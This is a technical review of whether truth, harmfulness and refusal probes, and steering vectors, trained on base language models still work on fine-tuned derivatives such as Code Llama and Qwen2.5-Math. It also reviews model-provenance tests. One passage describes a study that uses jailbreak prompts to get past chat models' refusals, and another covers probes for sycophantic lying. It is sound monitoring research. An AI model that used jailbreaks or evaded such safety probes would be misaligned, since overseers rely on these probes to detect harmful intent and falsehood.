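Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 7B, including Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B and Llemma 7B. Each of the 32 layers in these models has a feedforward block with thousands of hidden units. A unit has one input weight for every coordinate of the residual stream, so it responds to activations along a particular direction, much as a linear probe does. The test works layer by layer:

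1. Compute the cosine between the input weights of every unit in one model and every unit in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total cosine.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the units' original numbering, so that unit 1 goes with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on.
4. Convert this agreement into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong between unrelated models, and combine the p-values of all the layers.

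The numbering of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling a network's units along with their weights does not change what it computes. There is therefore no reason to expect the same numbering in two models that started from different random weights. A derivative starts with its base model's numbering and keeps it as long as the units remain recognisable. A second version of the test pairs the units by their activations on sequences of random tokens instead of by their weights.

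Zhu and colleagues also tested the plain distance between the two models' weights. They shuffled one model's hidden units and residual-stream coordinates 99 times, in ways that leave its output unchanged, and checked whether the unshuffled model was closer to the other model than the shuffled copies were. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. For comparison, they reported the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The table gives the logarithm of this divergence, so a less negative number means a larger difference.

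| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Trained from Llama 2? | Output divergence (log) | p, weight distance | p, units matched by weights | p, units matched by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
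| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Code Llama's predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of the first LLaMA and Amber do, although those two models share no weights with Llama 2. Llemma's predictions differ even more. All three tests on the models' internals still identify Code Llama and Llemma as derivatives of Llama 2.

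Raw weight distance can be misleading in the same way as the predictions. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues that some derivatives are further from their base model than unrelated models are. One reason may be that the distance between two sets of weights grows with the magnitude of the weights, whether or not the models are related. Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself removes this effect, because shuffling doesn't change the magnitudes.

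These results show that the coordinates of the residual stream still correspond, which is useful for applying an old probe. Coordinate 17 in Code Llama descends from coordinate 17 in Llama 2 and is still recognisably the same. The comparison of directions in the previous section depended on this assumption.

But the matching test would also succeed after rotations that leave an old probe close to useless. If a unit's input weights had turned by 80°, for example, their cosine with the original weights would still be about ten times the typical value for unrelated units, and the algorithm would probably match the unit to its original correctly. The test also does not need every unit to match. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of the units in each layer kept their counterparts and the others paired up at random, the combined p-value would still be below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

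Another of their experiments shows that the test's result depends little on the distance between the models' weights. They took Vicuna 7B v1.5, a chat model made from Llama 2 7B, and replaced one feedforward block at a time with a new block twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to imitate the old one. A more robust version of the test, which doesn't rely on how the units are numbered, still linked all 32 replacements to Llama 2. For this report's question, the cosines that the algorithm computes in its first step would be more informative than the p-values, because the average cosine between a unit and its counterpart would show roughly how far the units' input directions have turned.

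### CKA and the REEF results

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares activations instead of weights. Give the same $m$ texts to two models and write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for their activations on text $i$, after subtracting each model's average. Then fill in one table per model with the dot products between all pairs of texts:

$$K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j \qquad\qquad L_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j$$

A large entry means that the model gives the two texts similar activations. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, read as long vectors:

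$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This linear form of the measure equals 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way up to a common scale. It works even for models whose activations have different lengths.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, used CKA to detect derivatives of Llama 2 7B from 200 samples of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. At layer 18 the derivatives scored 0.9973 and unrelated models 0.2223. They then looked at derivatives with very different amounts of further training:

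| Derivative of Llama 2 7B | Further training, as listed in *REEF* | CKA with Llama 2 7B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 |

The high similarity scores don't establish that 700 billion tokens of code and mathematics leave Llama 2's representations almost intact, because the scores barely vary with the amount of training. Code Llama had 100,000 times as much training as the finance model and scores only 0.0003 lower, while Llemma, which started from Code Llama, scores higher than Code Llama does. Zhang and colleagues report similarities of about 0.97 even between *different* layers of Llama 2 and its derivatives. A measure that hardly distinguishes one layer from another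 can't be expected to detect a moderate rotation of one concept.

CKA also depends on the choice of texts. The gap in CKA between derivatives and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset. If the derivatives stayed close to 1 on ToxiGen, the unrelated models must have scored around 0.5. A CKA of 0.5 on toxic text therefore does not indicate that a harmfulness probe would transfer, since a probe from one independently trained model is meaningless in another.

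The *REEF* table also compares the models' weights directly. When Zhang and colleagues flattened all the weights of each model into one long vector, the cosine with Llama 2 was 0.0105 for Code Llama and 0.0098 for Llemma, which would suggest that their weights are almost unrelated to the original. This is hard to reconcile with the matched hidden units and is probably an artefact. WizardMath scored only 0.0250 by this method, but 0.9994 on a comparison that uses products of weights from the last two layers. An enlarged vocabulary could explain the discrepancy, because a few extra rows in the embedding table move every later number to a different position in the flattened vector. Code Llama has four extra tokens, and Chinese-LLaMA-2, which also has a larger vocabulary, scored 0.0127.

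### A perfect score with a useless probe

CKA depends only on dot products between activations of the same model, which a rotation leaves unchanged. For example, suppose a base model gives two true and two false statements the two-dimensional activations below, and the probe classifies a statement as true if its first coordinate is positive. Continued pretraining then rotates the whole space by 90°.

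| Statement | Base model | Derivative | Old probe, before | Old probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| True, B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| False, C | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 |
| False, D | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |

In both models, the dot products of A with A, B, C and D are 5, 3, −3 and −5. The other rows of the two tables also match, so CKA is exactly 1. The old probe gets all four statements right in the base model but only two of four in the derivative, which is chance. A new probe that reads the second coordinate would get all four right in the derivative. After half a turn, the old probe would get all four wrong, and CKA would still be 1.

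Zhang and colleagues consider CKA's insensitivity to the order of coordinates an advantage, because someone who had copied a model could reorder its coordinates to disguise the copy. When they reordered the coordinates of Llama 2 7B, the CKA between the original and reordered models was 1.0000. Any probe trained on the original with a fixed weight for each coordinate would have failed on the reordered model.

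A high score can also hide the loss of a concept altogether, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Take activations with two uncorrelated coordinates. The first reflects the topic of the text, has a standard deviation of 10 and is identical in both models. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and carries truth in the base model, but only noise in the derivative. With enough texts, CKA comes to

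$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.9999$$

although no probe, old or new, could find truth in the derivative. In Llama 2 7B the imbalance may be far greater, given the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in two of its coordinates.

High CKA and matched hidden units are more informative together than separately. The matching would fail if training had thoroughly scrambled the coordinates, which CKA can't detect. CKA would fall if training had greatly changed how texts are arranged along the dominant directions. Both tests could miss a rotation of, say, 50° in one concept direction.

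### A lower score for Qwen

Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, reproduced REEF as a baseline for their own detection method and got a CKA of 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If this number measures the same thing as the Llama 2 figure, which still needs to be checked, instruction tuning appears to have changed Qwen far more than 500 billion tokens of code changed Llama 2.

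Both studies used 200 TruthfulQA texts and linear CKA. Zeng and colleagues read the activation at the last token and divided every coordinate by its standard deviation, which they describe as REEF's convention. The main text of *REEF* specifies neither the token position nor this division. In the example with topic and truth, dividing gives the two coordinates equal weight and lowers CKA from 0.9999 to 0.5 for the same models. If the high scores for Code Llama and Llemma came from unscaled activations, scaling alone could account for the gap.

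If both studies did scale their activations, something else must explain the difference. The choice of layer could be one factor. Zeng and colleagues used the nineteenth layer of each model (index 18, counting from zero), which is about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers but nearer the middle of Llama 2 7B's 32. Instruction tuning might also have an especially strong effect at the last token of a text, where a chat model may be preparing to respond. Zeng and colleagues' 34 models include both Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, so running the same script on that pair would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

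The collection also includes Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but Zeng and colleagues publish only summary results for their REEF baseline. For each of 22 models, they ranked up to 19 candidate parents by CKA. The true parent ranked in the top three for 21 models and first for 15. For the other seven, a different model resembled the derivative more than its true parent did. Most of the 22 models were made by instruction tuning or compression, and only three belonged to the group that covers code, mathematics and other specialised tasks.

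A probe can also keep working when CKA is low. If truth were in the large, unchanged coordinate of the example and topic in the small one, the scaled CKA would again be 0.5, and the old truth probe would work as well as before.

### Swapping parts between base model and derivative

A more demanding comparison puts parts of one model into the other and checks whether the combined model still works. A layer from the base model was trained on input in that model's format, and its weights read fixed directions, as a probe trained on the base model does. If the layer still works inside a derivative, many of those directions must still carry usable information.

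Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, swapped layers between base models and versions trained further on a second language. Exchanging half of the parameters lowered performance by only 0.3%. They conclude that the ability to solve tasks lies in the middle layers, a preserved "semantic hub" where meaning depends little on the language of the text. The surrounding layers, which connect this hub to words, adapt to the new language. The attention weights, however, had changed more than the feedforward weights, and replacing them did substantial damage.

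If code and mathematics worked like a second language, a probe in the middle layers would have the best chance of transferring. A model can learn French largely by translating in its first and last layers, because a French sentence can mean the same as an English one. But a Python program or a proof often has no everyday equivalent, so predicting it may require new features in the middle layers. Code Llama also receives English test sentences as the same tokens as Llama 2, so training is less likely to change how its outer layers process them.

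In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of OLMo 2, a family of open models, on mathematics, code, instruction data or ordinary web text, mostly for 20 billion tokens. In the feedforward blocks, the later layers changed more than the earlier ones, and the pattern was similar for mathematics, instruction data and text. Tran and colleagues also found more change towards the end of the network, but in their results the change grew from the middle outwards. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the last two layers may also be consistent with greater change in the later layers. The cosine with Llama 2 was 0.255 for Code Llama and 0.226 for Llemma, but without figures for other layers, the comparison can't show that the last ones changed most.

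Borodin and colleagues also used the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into the directions it reads, the directions it writes to, and a strength for each pair:

$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The strengths in $\Sigma$ hardly changed, and putting the base model's strengths back into the trained model made no difference to its quality, so the adaptation lay in the directions. In the attention heads, these directions turned more with training on mathematics and instruction data than with training on ordinary text. This indicates that the content of the new corpus matters as well as the additional training. A comparison of Llama 2 with Code Llama lacks a control like the run on ordinary text.

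These rotations don't translate directly into rotations of a concept. When two strengths are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can turn the corresponding directions a long way:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here the singular directions rotate by 32°, although the matrix still maps every input to within about 1% of its previous output. Borodin and colleagues found the largest rotations at peaks in the distribution of strengths, where many strengths are close together. Some of the rotation may therefore have little effect on the activations.

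Their swapping experiments avoid this ambiguity by restoring attention heads in the mathematics models to their state before continued pretraining. With a suitable choice of heads, they could restore up to 60% without a significant loss. Restoring about 15% in the 7B model raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by up to 4%. Averaging the weights of models trained on different domains also produced working models, which would be unlikely if each domain had led to its own coordinates.

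Old components can still work with the activations of a model trained further on mathematics, at least after a short run without learning-rate rewarming. The 7B model's 20 billion additional tokens amount to 0.5% of its original 4 trillion, whereas Code Llama 7B added 25%. The learning rate started at its value from the end of pretraining and fell to zero. The tolerance also depended on the base model. When Borodin and colleagues restored heads in a model that had begun with only 20 billion tokens of pretraining, its performance declined rapidly.

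## Tests of base-model probes on derivatives

Attention heads from the base model can keep working inside a mathematics model only if many of the directions they read have survived, but this doesn't show which concepts those directions represent. A probe trained on the base model and applied to the derivative tests one named concept. The published tests cover chat models, distilled reasoning models and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. Nobody appears to have published base-model probe scores for Code Llama, Llemma, Qwen2.5-Math or a medical derivative, so all the evidence comes from related cases, some much closer than others.

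### A truth classifier from Llama 2

Before turning to CKA, Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They joined TruthfulQA questions to true and false answers, recorded Llama 2's activations on the combined texts, and trained classifiers on four fifths of the data to separate true from false. They then applied these classifiers unchanged to other models' activations on the remaining fifth. Some of the classifiers were neural networks, but one was linear and so counts as a probe. The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy in per cent, measured at the layer it was trained on.

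| Model | 7B, layer 18 | 7B, layer 24 | 7B, layer 30 | 13B, layer 24 | 13B, layer 32 | 13B, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 74.5 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 74.4 | 72.3 | 70.6 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 78.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 81.9 |
| Xwin-LM | 74.2 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 75.8 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 80.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
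| Four unrelated models | 45–51 | 48–52 | 50–53 | 43–53 | 50–52 | 48–53 |

Chinese-LLaMA-2 is the most relevant derivative in the table because it had 13 billion tokens of further training, much of it on Chinese text, judging by its name. The other three are chat models. Averaged over the three layers, the old probe lost 5.0 percentage points on Chinese-LLaMA-2 at 7B and 3.3 at 13B. No other derivative had a larger average loss at either size, but Llama 2 Chat came close, at 4.8 and 3.0.

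When Zhang and colleagues applied Llama 2 7B's layer-18 probe to layer 24 of the same model, its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.2%. Further training on 13 billion tokens reduced the probe's accuracy at layer 18 by about half as much.

The drop in accuracy can also be expressed as a rotation of the truth direction. If the two classes are spherical Gaussians with equal variance and the threshold is midway between them, accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, so 80.0% corresponds to a separation $d'$ of 1.69 and 75.8% to 1.40. If rotation were the only cause of the drop, the direction would have turned by about 34° in the 7B model and 29° at layer 24 of the 13B model. The actual rotations could be smaller, because accuracy also falls when all the scores shift relative to the threshold, or larger if further training moved true and false answers apart. AUCs and a probe trained on each derivative would help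 separate these explanations, but the published results include neither.

The accuracies at layer 18 are all multiples of 1/636 to within rounding, which suggests a test set of 636 answers. Each figure would then have a margin of error of about three points either way, so small differences between the derivatives mean little.

It is also doubtful how much the classifier from Llama 2 tracks truth. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. The classifier from Llama 2 may likewise depend on something peculiar to TruthfulQA, such as the style of its false answers. If so, its success on Chinese-LLaMA-2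 shows only that the derivative still represents that feature as Llama 2 does.

The tables of linear results don't include Code Llama or Llemma, although Zhang and colleagues computed CKA scores for both on the same dataset. Both models' activations are the size the classifier expects, so the missing accuracies should be easy to obtain.

### Truth probes after fine-tuning and chat training

Liu and colleagues trained probes on 41 datasets at once to find a broader truth direction. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the residual stream, and reached about 70% accuracy on kinds of task absent from their training. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat on the same 41 datasets to judge whether answers were correct, and applied the old probes unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The probes' accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic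 regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for the difference of means. The fine-tuned model's own judgments were correct 77.7% of the time.

A probe can become more accurate without retraining if the model's further training involves the concept it detects. Training on Python files involves little judging of factual claims, so the gain is a poor guide to how a probe for truth would perform on Code Llama. The gain mainly shows that fine-tuning strengthened a distinction close to its original direction instead of building a new one elsewhere.

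Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, carried probes from base models to their chat versions, using Gemma 2 at two sizes and Yi-6B. Their probes predicted numbers instead of classes:

1. Give the base model a neutral sentence that names a country, an occupation, a political figure or an invented person, and record the activation at the last token.
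2. Ask the base model for a number that a chat model would often refuse to give, such as a rating of the country on some sensitive measure.
3. Train a linear probe to predict that number from the activation.
4. Apply the probe unchanged to the chat model's activations, and compare its predictions with the numbers the chat model gives when a jailbreak prompt gets past its refusal.

For many of the questions, the base-model probes correlated with the chat model's answers about as well as the chat model's own probes did. They did best on countries. They sometimes did much worse on political figures and invented names, though in many of the weak cases the chat model's own probe was weak too. The base-model probes also transferred more reliably when the jailbreak prompt gave the chat model five worked examples than when it had the model play a character.

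A correlation, like an AUC, can stay high while the predicted numbers become wrong. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report each probe at its best layer, which probably inflates the scores of both old and new probes.

Chat training may also narrow what a truth probe detects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences and fictional worlds, then tested them on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

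Ying and colleagues trained separate probes for each model, so this was not a transfer test. The models may also have been tested on different examples, because the dataset consists of lies that a model itself produced. Even so, the result suggests that after a model is trained further, an old truth probe could still classify plain facts correctly but no longer detect a related kind of falsehood. Checking a Llama 2 truth probe on Code Llama with simple statements about geography would not reveal this failure.

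### Refusal directions in fine-tuned models

For harmfulness, some evidence again comes from research on detecting copied models. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, identify a model's origin by its refusal vector. At each layer, they take the difference between the mean last-token activations for harmful and harmless prompts and scale it to length one. They then average these vectors over the middle layers and compare models by the cosine between their averages.

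They tested popular derivatives of seven models, with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters. For ordinary fine-tuning, the cosines ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, which corresponds to rotations of 47° to 21°. For the lighter LoRA adapters, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. Independently trained models had cosines below 0.01 on average. (Xu and Sheng state elsewhere that standard derivatives score above 0.80, but several in their own table don't.)

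One of these derivatives, UltraMedical-8B, is a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its refusal vector has a cosine of 0.728 with that of a compressed copy of its parent, which is a rotation of 43°. By the cosine rule, this rotation would lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.82, so an old probe would still be useful.

This is an estimate from an angle, because Xu and Sheng did not apply a probe to the model. The angle is also uncertain, because their method as described doesn't standardise the coordinates, and unscaled cosines were unstable in Tsatsos's models. The starting model had also already learned to refuse, so the vector probably mixes the harmfulness of a request with the model's tendency to refuse it.

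### Harmfulness probes after distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos provides the fullest transfer test, using four base models and two derivatives of each. One derivative was the developer's instruction-tuned model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with R1, its stronger reasoning model.

Tsatsos trained probes to separate the 250 safe prompts in XSTest from its 200 unsafe ones. The two kinds share alarming words by design, so a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activations at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. He divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type in the same group as its unsafe counterpart, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. He then applied the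 base model's probe to the derivatives unchanged, with the same standardisation of the coordinates.

| Base model | Old probe on base | Distilled: old probe | Distilled: own probe | Rotation | Instruction-tuned: old probe | Instruction-tuned: own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
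| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe's AUC on each derivative was between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than that of a new probe trained on that derivative, which is a small loss. Comparing the old probe's AUC on the derivatives with its AUC on the base model gives changes of between −0.011 and +0.027. This understates the loss because the derivatives were somewhat easier to probe, since a new probe did better on every derivative than the old probe had done on the base model.

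Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, whose prompts he had not used for training. It combines 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful with 655 toxic ones. The base-model probes' AUC on the derivatives was between 0.015 lower and 0.053 higher than on the base models. On the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, these probes scored about 0.06 below probes trained on the derivatives themselves. On the instruction-tuned mathematics model, the base-model probe scored 0.76 and the new one 0.74.

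Losses on particular topics can be larger than the average loss. With the layer fixed at 17, the probe's AUC on the distilled Llama model was 0.125 lower than on the base model for prompts about historical events, and 0.062 lower for prompts about privacy.

The size of the rotation doesn't explain where the old probes did well. The two smallest rotations, both about 17°, came with AUC changes of +0.027 and +0.006, and the four largest came with changes between −0.011 and +0.010.

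An ordinary angle treats all directions alike, even those along which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues instead weight the cosine between two probes by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w, w') = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{w'^{\top}\Sigma\, w'}}$$

Within Llama 3.3 70B, this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truth did on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The earlier formula for separation gives a reason to expect something similar between models. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the derivative's classes and $w' = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is the derivative's best linear probe, the weighted cosine between $w$ and $w'$ equals the share of the best probe's separation that the old probe $w$ keeps. Computing it requires a good new probe, so it is better suited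 to explaining a failed transfer than to predicting one.

Distillation also turned directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from arbitrary labels. For 35 of them he divided the eight groups of prompts into two halves, and for the other three he used whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The safety direction turned slightly more than all of those 35 directions in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the mathematics family. The prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in every family. Most such directions therefore seem to rotate by 30° to 35° in this kind of distillation. Anyone who found a 35° rotation of the harmfulness direction in Code Llama would need similar controls before concluding that training on code had affected harmfulness in particular.

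### What the harmfulness probes detect

A harmfulness probe might still work after further training because it relies on simple features of the wording, which almost any language model has to represent. Tsatsos checked this with classifiers that used only the text of the prompts. The best one, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. The gap was smaller on OR-Bench, where the text classifier had an AUC of 0.640 and the probes had 0.669 to 0.840, with the Llama 3.1 8B probe only 0.03 ahead of the classifier.

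The probes thus detect more than the wording, at least on XSTest. But part of what transferred may have been sensitivity to alarming language, which could survive long training on code even if a finer distinction between harmful and harmless intentions did not. It would be sensible to report a text-only score with any future result for Code Llama.

The probes' threshold also transferred less well than their ranking of prompts. At the default threshold on the base models, the probes caught 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts but wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sound harmful. They wrongly flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign OR-Bench prompts when Tsatsos applied them to the distilled models, although their AUC hardly changed. Changing the model therefore adds to the threshold errors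 that changing the dataset already causes.

### The untested step to Qwen2.5-Math

Tsatsos used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, training a probe on it and applying the probe to models derived from it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was itself produced by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B on a mathematics corpus of over a trillion tokens. Tsatsos did not test whether a probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B still works after that step.

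His results do show that a linear probe can still read harmfulness after continued pretraining on mathematics. A probe newly trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUC of 0.878 with XSTest and 0.747 with OR-Bench. The XSTest score was the lowest of the four base models, but the OR-Bench score was higher than those of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. It is unknown whether a probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B would also work on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

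Training for mathematics may rotate the direction further than general chat training does, though the evidence is weak. The direction rotated by 33.6° in the instruction-tuned mathematics model, twice as far as in the instruction-tuned versions of the 14B and 32B Qwen models. However, those two models are larger, and the direction rotated by 24.2° in Llama 3.1 8B under general instruction tuning, so size could explain part of the difference.

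### Missing tests for sentiment and medicine

Nobody appears to have published a test of a base model's sentiment probe, unchanged, on any derivative. Zhang and colleagues used SST2, a standard collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, but only to compute CKA. Nobody seems to have published a transfer of any probe to a medical derivative either. The closest result is the cosine for UltraMedical-8B, which compares two directions and involves no classification.

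We can't assume that the results for truth and harmfulness hold for sentiment. In medical writing, "positive" and "negative" often reverse their everyday meaning, since a positive biopsy is usually bad news. According to Masip and colleagues, features that recur in a changed role are the most at risk, so a sentiment direction might move more in Meditron than in Code Llama, whose new corpus contains less emotional language. This is conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by running the old probe separately on film reviews and on clinical notes.

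Medical training would also complicate a truth test because it teaches the model new facts. An old truth probe might do better on medical statements simply because the derivative can identify more of the true ones. An unchanged probe improved substantially on Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which had become better at a related task. To isolate the effect on the direction, the test would have to use statements that both the base model and the derivative already classify correctly.

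Harmfulness probes might also produce more false alarms in a medical setting. Questions about lethal doses or the effects of poisons are routine in toxicology, but they resemble the benign OR-Bench prompts that the probes misclassified. More false alarms on a hospital's queries could therefore come from the queries rather than from the derivative. Running the same queries through the base model would separate the two causes.

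### From billions of tokens to hundreds of billions

The tested derivatives had far less further training than Code Llama 7B, which was trained on a further 500 billion tokens. Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder had even more. Of the tested derivatives, Chinese-LLaMA-2 had 13 billion tokens, and one pass over DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be 4 billion if they average 5,000 tokens each, which is only a guess.

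Some differences besides the number of tokens also make the existing results look optimistic. Distillation on written answers, like instruction tuning, normally leaves the prompt out of the loss. Tsatsos took his activations from the prompt, so training had changed them only indirectly, whereas continued pretraining trains the model directly on the kind of text a probe reads.

Chat training also tends to use the concept of harmfulness, because it teaches a model to answer some requests and decline others. This may be why probes trained on the instruction-tuned models did better than probes trained on their base models, by 0.016 to 0.052. A corpus of code contains few refusals of harmful requests, so training on it may do less to keep the concept distinct, but may also be less likely to reorganise it. The published tests don't show which effect is stronger.

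If the drop for Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B reflects a rotation of about 34°, the truth direction in Code Llama would have to turn almost twice as far, to 60°, before a probe lost half its separation. Whether 500 billion tokens are enough for that depends on how rotation grows with training, which can't be determined from two derivatives at 4 and 13 billion tokens, with different methods and concepts. The learning rate may matter too, since a short run at a high rate can change the weights more than a longer one at a low rate.

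The case for reuse is therefore strongest for the smaller medical derivatives. BioMistral's 3 billion tokens and PMC-LLaMA's 27 billion are similar in scale to the further training after which old probes have still worked. A probe from the right starting model would probably still rank most examples correctly, though its threshold would need checking. Reusing a probe on Meditron, which was trained on 46.7 billion tokens, requires a moderate extrapolation. For Code Llama and Llemma, any guess about whether a probe would still work would rest mainly on the comparisons of whole models, which cannot detect a rotation of one concept's direction.

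Comparing activations could show how far these larger derivatives lie outside the tested range. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos computed the cosine between each prompt's activation in the base model and in the derivative. The averages were between 0.79 and 0.96 for the distilled models and at least 0.9998 for models trained by reinforcement learning alone. For the latter, the old probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. The same calculation for Llama 2 and Code Llama would need no labels and no new probe. An average near 0.9 would make the distillation results more relevant to Code Llama, although the harmfulness direction could still have moved more than the activations as a whole. An average of 0.5 would mean that Code Llama had changed much more than any of the tested derivatives.

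## Tests of steering vectors on derivatives

Steering is a stricter test of whether a direction transfers to a derivative than probing is, because the derivative's later layers must also respond to the vector as the base model's did. Nobody appears to have published a test that steers a code, mathematics or medical derivative with a sentiment, truth or harmfulness vector from its base model. The closest experiment transfers vectors between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, but those vectors are meant to raise accuracy on mathematics problems.

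### Vectors trained to solve mathematics problems

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, obtained their steering vectors by reinforcement learning instead of subtracting averages. They froze a model's weights, gave every layer a vector that started at zero, and trained only the vectors. In a 7B Qwen model, that leaves only about 100,000 numbers to train. A training step works like this:

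1. The model, with the current vectors added to its activations, writes 16 solutions to each of 128 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward.
3. Subtracting the average reward for the problem from a solution's own reward gives the solution's advantage.
4. The vectors change so that solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable.

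In symbols, the vectors move along the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of solution $y$ to problem $x$, $r$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward for that problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

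Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% on six mathematics benchmarks with its own steering vectors, compared with 14.3% before training and 43.8% when Sinii and colleagues trained all the weights. The training procedure favours any vector that produces more correct answers, so the vectors need not represent a concept as a truth direction does.

To test transfer, they took the full set of vectors from one model, the donor, and added it unchanged to a related model, the recipient. They then normalised the gain:

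$$G = \frac{S_{\text{donor's vectors}} - S_{\text{no vectors}}}{S_{\text{own vectors}} - S_{\text{no vectors}}}$$

All three scores $S$ are measured on the recipient. A normalised gain of 0 means the donor's vectors left the score unchanged, and 1 means they worked as well as vectors trained on the recipient. The table gives the average score in per cent, with the normalised gain in brackets.

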